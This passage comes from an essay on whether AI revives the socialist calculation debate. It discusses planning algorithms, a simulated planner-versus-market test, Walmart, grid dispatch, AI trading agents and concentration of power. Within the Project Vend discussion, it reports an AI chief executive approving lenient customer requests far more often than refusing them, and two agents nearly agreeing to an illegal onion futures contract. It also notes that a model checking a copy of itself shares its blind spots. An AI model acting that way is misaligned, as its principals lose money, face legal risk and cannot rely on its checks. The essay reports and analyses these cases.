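| 2 | 93.3 | 68.1 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| Limit | 105 | 80 |

The plan balances at 105 units of coal and 80 of steel. Industry uses 45 of the coal (21 in the mines and 24 in the steelworks) and 50 of the steel, which leaves 60 units of coal and 30 of steel for consumers.

How long it takes to compute a plan for millions of products depends on the method. Cockshott and Cottrell (1999), in *Economic planning, computers and labor values*, estimate the time for a closely related calculation, the labour needed to make each product. With the textbook method, ten times as many products take a thousand times as long, and an economy with 10 million products would have taken a fast machine of the time more than 3,000 years. But most products need only a few hundred direct inputs, so nearly all the entries in the matrix of inputs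 are zero. By skipping the zeros and repeatedly correcting an approximate answer, the same machine could finish in about six seconds. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, computed plans for invented economies with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on a desktop computer, each in under 20 seconds.

These calculations produce a balanced plan, but not necessarily a good one. In the example, each product has one recipe and the planner already knows what consumers should get, so there is nothing to choose. Real planners could make steel in several ways and would have to decide how to divide scarce inputs among goods. To find the best plan they would need linear programming, a method for maximising a total subject to constraints, and its computing time rises much faster as the problem grows. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician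 Cosma Shalizi (2012), uses an upper bound on this time that grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. At that rate, a problem with a thousand times as many variables would take about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million products, and Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could plan for that many in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as separate goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes about a thousand years. Settling for a plan that is provably close to the best saves very little time. Computing only the prices, as Lange suggested in 1967 for long-term investment, does not help either, because as far as Shalizi knew, finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

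Cockshott and Cottrell accept that linear programming is very difficult at this scale, and settle for a good plan without proof that it is near the best. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott had earlier tested a method that moves resources from industries well ahead of their targets to those furthest behind. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of industries, up to 3,750. This seems a reasonable compromise, since no market finds the best possible allocation either. Shalizi's figure is also a worst-case guarantee, and computers have become much faster since 2012. The computing objection is therefore weak if planners only want a workable plan, though it still has some force if they promise the best one.

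Shalizi points out that planners with faster computers would still have to specify their goals, which Gmeiner and Harper also stressed, and would still need accurate data. Suppose a unit of coal actually needs 0.3 units of steel, but the matrix contains 0.4 because the figure is old or a manager has padded it. The correct plan would be 100 units of coal and about 67 of steel, but the planner orders a fifth too much steel. Samothrakis, who favours planning, considers computation a solved problem but calls the objection about knowledge "still very valid".

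### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner and a market in the same simulated economies, which had 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner received consumer demand data with an average error of about 3 per cent, solved the input–output equations, and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjusted their output over ten rounds as prices rose in sectors with shortages and fell in those with surpluses. A separate part of the program then scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, and combined the scores using 25 sets of weights.

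In five worlds held back for testing, the planner's mean loss was 0.110, against 0.313 for the market and 0.270 for a second market with smoother prices and more emergency supply. The planner beat the second market in every world under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero then searched for shocks that would make the planner lose and found none. The planner also won in all of a further hundred worlds.

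Such a complete win is a reason for suspicion, and Fernández Salguero openly describes the flaws in the comparison. The most basic is that only the planner uses the production matrix. Firms in the simulated market make steel without buying coal. They do not have to find inputs, but they also never face a higher price when coal is short, so the market cannot convey scarcity through prices, which is what Hayek admired it for. The scoring adds to the problem by comparing the planner's total output with consumer demand alone. In the two-product example, a planner who produced only 70 of the 105 units of coal needed would seem to have met consumers' demand for 60, although industry would need many of the 70.

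The simulated market also lacks producers in many sectors, because the program assigns 140 firms at random to 150 sectors. In a representative world, 61 sectors, about 41 per cent, had no firm. These sectors receive some supply automatically, but no firm can enter them, however high the price rises. In a real market, unmet demand would give firms a reason to enter. The planner, meanwhile, sets a target for every sector without having to find anyone to build the factories. Running more test worlds cannot correct this, because the same program generates them all.

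The rules give the planner other advantages. It tries to meet at least 94 per cent of demand for essential goods wherever capacity allows, and unmet demand for essentials is one of the main penalties in the scoring. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet and the market 78 per cent. But a market with strategic reserves or rationing might have done far better, so the result mostly shows that having a rule for emergencies helps. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance, which excludes one of the outcomes critics of planning fear most.

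A separate test of incentives shows little about misreporting. The program generates 1,500 needs and compares a case where everyone reports honestly with one where everyone exaggerates by between 15 and 140 per cent. Resources are shared out in proportion to the reports, so if everybody doubled their request, nobody would get any more. The program would have to let one participant lie while the others told the truth to show whether anyone benefits from lying. It also compares each report with a tamper-proof audit figure that is usually close to the truth, and heavily penalises large differences. Lying fails under these conditions, but a planner with such an audit would hardly need the reports.

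The simulation leaves out discovery almost entirely. Innovation appears only as a penalty that grows under certain shocks, and neither the planner nor the firms can invent a product or find a cheaper production method. The simulation therefore doesn't test Boettke and Candela's main argument. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer version in which everyone has to obtain inputs, firms can enter empty sectors, and both sides can innovate and make mistakes. Fernández Salguero expects that the planner would probably no longer win every time in this version.

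## What working systems show about coordination and control

Real companies have to buy their inputs, unlike the firms in Fernández Salguero's simulated market, and some already plan on a very large scale. Retail chains, electricity grids and AI agents that trade are therefore better evidence on central coordination than the simulation, although they all still depend on private owners.

### Retail chains

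In the 1980s the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields ran its stores with a computer system at headquarters. The system used live forecasts of customer traffic to produce instructions for each store on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote co-founder Debbi Fields as saying that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

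From 1987, a private satellite network gave Walmart's headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, the sales of every product in every store as they happened. By 1991, another system was automatically generating each store's restocking orders and sharing the data with suppliers. Managers in Bentonville, rather than store managers, decided what each store would sell and how much of it.

Hayek gave surplus stock as an example of local knowledge, but Walmart's headquarters can find it in any of the company's stores. This is evidence against one version of the knowledge problem, because it shows that at least some facts about time and place can reach a centre if a till or scanner records them.

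Walmart never faced Mises's problem. It can compare building a warehouse with hiring more lorries in money, because many other companies also buy land, steel and diesel, and their bidding sets the prices. If the warehouse is a mistake, Walmart loses money. A board that owned every company would have no outside prices. The economist Lynne Kiesling, who writes Knowledge Problem, distinguishes computation, the processing of data, from economic calculation, which uses relative prices to work out what a resource would be worth in another use. Walmart does a huge amount of computation, but its economic calculation relies on prices set outside the company.

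A publicly owned Walmart could perhaps use prices posted by a planning board, as a follower of Lange might argue. But we can't infer from Walmart's success with market prices whether the board's prices would be any good.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see these companies as early signs of the centralisation their model predicts. The four largest American retailers made less than 15 per cent of retail sales in the 1970s and make over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017.

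Modern AI cannot have caused most of this, because the trend is decades older. Information technology in general is a more likely cause, since several studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite find that companies investing heavily in it grow larger. However, companies that grow for other reasons can also afford more computers. Another possible cause is that private-equity firms have been buying up small businesses and merging them into chains.

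National concentration can rise without reducing shoppers' choice. If ten equal towns each have two independent grocers of the same size, any four grocers have 20 per cent of national sales. If a chain then opens a shop in every town and takes a third of the trade, the four largest companies have 43 per cent, but shoppers in each town can choose among three shops instead of two. Something similar may have happened in America, because one of the studies attributes most of the rise since 1990 to retailers expanding into new areas.

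### Electricity dispatch

Electricity is closer to Lange's scheme because a central operator calculates the prices. Supply has to match demand almost instantly, and power sent along one line affects the others, so generators and customers can't rely on separate deals alone to keep the grid working. In much of the United States, an independent system operator runs the wholesale market. On Streetwise Professor, Pirrong likens this arrangement to the Lange–Lerner model.

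Power station owners submit offers to supply electricity and buyers submit bids for it, each for a particular place and hour, or sometimes for an interval as short as five minutes. The operator enters these into an optimisation program, a version of linear programming that also handles yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start up a plant. The program produces a schedule for every plant and a price for every location, and the operator revises the schedule as conditions change.

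Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts for an hour. A dam and a gas plant in the countryside can supply it over a power line, and an oil plant is in the city.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Offer per MWh | Output if the line has room | Output if the line can carry only 80 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 60 | $20 | 60 | 60 |
| Gas | 50 | $35 | 40 | 20 |
| Oil (in the city) | 40 | $80 | 0 | 20 |

If the line has room, one more megawatt-hour would come from the gas plant, so the price is $35 everywhere and the dam is paid that too. If the line can carry only 80 megawatts, the price is still $35 in the countryside but $80 in the city, where any extra power has to come from the oil plant. A slightly bigger line would save the $45 difference on each additional megawatt-hour it carried.

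These are shadow prices of the kind Lange wanted planners to compute in 1967. Operators have calculated them for about 30 years, showing that a central computer can coordinate many rival producers, at least for a single product.

The operator still relies on the owners for its data. It needs to know only the price the gas plant's owner offers, not what the plant really costs to run. In the example, when the line has spare capacity, the owner could offer power at $79 instead of $35 and still sell 40 megawatts, because power from the oil plant is more expensive. That would earn an extra $1,760 an hour. If a second gas plant of the same size offered power at $36, the first would sell nothing at $79. Competition therefore prevents much of the overstatement of costs that a planned economy would need an honest-reporting rule to prevent, but it works badly when an owner has few rivals.

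Private owners also decide whether to build new plants, and they lose money if they guess wrong. High prices in the city may suggest that a plant there would be profitable, but somebody has to forecast whether those prices will last. If the state owned all the plants, the program could calculate the same schedule from the same offers, but officials would have to decide which plants to build and find a way to get honest offers from managers.

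Admirers of Hayek disagree about what to call this system. On MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, Robert Bradley calls it a central planning scheme in crisis and a variant of market socialism. Kiesling has also used Hayek's work to criticise the operators, in an article with Stephen Littlechild on the Texas blackout that she mentions in an exchange with Bradley on the same blog. But when Mark Christie, a federal energy commissioner, dismissed the operators' markets as "administrative constructs", she replied in Knowledge Problem's *What Makes A Market A Market?* that all markets are constructs to some degree. "Central planning" and "market" each fit in part, because the operator controls the calculation and the rules while the owners control the offers and the capital.

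### AI agents that trade

AI agents, which act for someone over many steps, could make markets work better without a central operator choosing who gets what. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated market they built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about their menus and facilities, received offers and paid for one.

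Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two restaurant features, such as outdoor seating. A suitable order was worth twice the average price of its items, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing. If a customer wanted outdoor seating and the items cost $10 on average, an agent that paid $9 at a suitable restaurant gained the customer $11, while one that paid $9 at a restaurant without outdoor seating lost the customer $9.

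When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gains for customers. They did less well when they had to search for themselves. Total gains also fell as the number of search results rose from three to 100, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents had a severe bias towards the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer, so a market like this would reward restaurants more for replying quickly than for cooking well.

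These models are now old, and newer ones may choose better, but the design would still limit what the experiment can show. Bansal and colleagues present it as a study of market design, not of Hayek's argument, and they drew the menu prices at random beforehand. The experiment can therefore show whether agents find good offers, but not whether their trading produces prices that reflect scarcity.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its Claude model ran a small shop selling real goods in the company's office. The shop lost money at first. In the second phase, Anthropic gave it a newer model, better records and a rule to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thought the procedures were among the most useful changes.

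The shop also got an AI chief executive, which was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures. A planning authority that used one copy of a model to check another might have the same problem, with much more at stake.

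Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, moved on to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Like the original shop, these businesses buy and sell in an existing market.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a market made up of agents. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Their agents then negotiated without consulting them and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees actually exchanged the goods. One received a snowboard identical to one he already owned, so his agent had inferred his taste very well but not what he still needed.

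Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.70 more as a seller and paid about $2.50 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The participants were volunteers from one company, but the result suggests that people may not realise when a weak agent is costing them money.

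Anthropic doesn't mention Hayek in its account of either project, but both are relevant to his argument. Sandbu hopes that AI planners can use information that prices leave out, but trading agents could get some of it too, by asking a supplier why its price has gone up. Better AI may therefore help markets as well as planners, so it is unfair to compare planners that have AI with markets that don't.

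Trading agents are also hard to oversee, because they can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa. A runaway auction between agents does little harm if nobody can exchange their tokens for money, but it could empty people's bank accounts if the tokens convert into dollars. Tomasev and colleagues want guardrails in place beforehand, backed by technical systems and laws. They are concerned here more with safety and oversight than with Hayek's dispersed knowledge, but somebody would still have to control the guardrails.

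### Who would hold control

Even a planner that could coordinate an economy perfectly might use its power badly. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu makes this point in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, which Diplomatic Courier published as *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu writes that Stalin did not lack information and used what he had to take as much grain as possible. Better harvest data would presumably have helped him take more.

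Acemoglu then applies Hayek's argument to the AI companies. He thinks their business is centralising information, that control of data keeps out competitors, and that much of humanity could get its information from the same model. He concludes that people who want decentralisation may have to embrace regulation. The two companies he named, Google and Microsoft, now compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a few companies could still have enormous influence.

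Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which economic concentration could become political power:

- Large companies can spend more on lobbying and on shaping what governments discuss. This route is much older than AI.
- Companies whose AI systems search, summarise and select the news can influence what the public knows.
- If AI reduces the rewards for learning, people may invest less in education, which is associated with political participation and stable democracy.

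They consider the last of these an open question, and think the danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account.

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs over the internet during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Earlier technology created more work for people who process information, because motors replaced muscle and electricity carried messages. Myerson thinks the large, literate middle class that did this work may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace the networkers, which would make big companies and government departments cheaper to run, but he worries that it would also leave them in the hands of fewer people.

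His remedy is to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. Myerson (2021) had already given a theoretical reason for this, using a model of local governments in which only residents can see how good their public services are. If a national leader appoints and dismisses local officials, national politics can interfere with holding them accountable. For instance, a president might keep a mayor who neglects the roads but delivers votes, even if AI let the president see every pothole. Myerson's argument, like Hayek's, relies on local knowledge, but the problem it identifies is one of incentives, so better information at the centre does not solve it.

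Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will allow organisations to run without people. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they describe language models as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, can reorganise relations among people. A person who consults a model indirectly consults the many people who wrote its training text. In an earlier article with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they cite Hayek's view that prices summarise a hugely complicated economy.

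The comparison with prices is helpful, but models and prices differ in who controls them. Nobody chooses the price of tin in a competitive market, whereas a company chooses which texts to train a model on and how the model should respond. Millions of people who rely on the same model therefore also rely on that company's choices.

### Hayek on both sides

In *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in City Journal in September 2026, Adam Thierer uses Hayek to argue against government control of AI. He compares the debate about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, to the socialist calculation debate. He objects to proposals such as pauses in development, compulsory "kill switches", nationalisation and a licensing agency. Hayek warned against the "pretence of knowledge" in his 1974 Nobel lecture, and Thierer thinks regulators who try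 to guide humanity's technological future are guilty of it. He asks whose values the systems would follow and who would have authority to impose them.

Hayek's argument supports some of this. An agency that licensed each new use of AI would have to predict its benefits before anybody had tried it, and a mistaken refusal would leave little evidence of the mistake. Nationalising the leading labs would also leave people with nowhere else to take a rejected idea.

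Hayek's argument gives much less support to a general case against safety rules. A regulator can test whether a model helps people make weapons without knowing what every user wants. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that governments could ban poisonous substances and limit working hours without destroying competition. Markets also correct mistakes best when the people who make them bear the losses and others can learn from the failure. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would be people who had never bought it and could not have learned of the danger from its price.

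Kiesling thinks Acemoglu misreads Hayek's 1945 article. In a later issue of Knowledge Problem, she describes Hayek's problem as one of coordinating people whose knowledge and plans are private. On this reading, storing a great deal of information does not by itself make a company a central planner. Unlike a factory manager under a compulsory plan, a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot what to stock can ignore the answer or try another chatbot.

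Still, Hayek relied on capable people making different forecasts, so that one person's mistake would not become everybody's. If most shopkeepers followed the same model, they would overstock the same goods at the same time. This supports Acemoglu's worry about a single dominant model, especially if switching is difficult. It also favours rules that require little knowledge from the regulator, such as letting customers take their data to a competitor, over rules that require a great deal, such as specifying the best model for each purpose. Licensing could increase the concentration Acemoglu fears if only the largest companies could afford to comply.

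The fear of concentrated power does not depend on the knowledge problem. If AI could gather all the facts and make an excellent plan, Hayek's 1945 objection would be much weaker, but whoever controlled the AI would have more power than any previous planner. Even Stalin's grain collectors needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and some could refuse.
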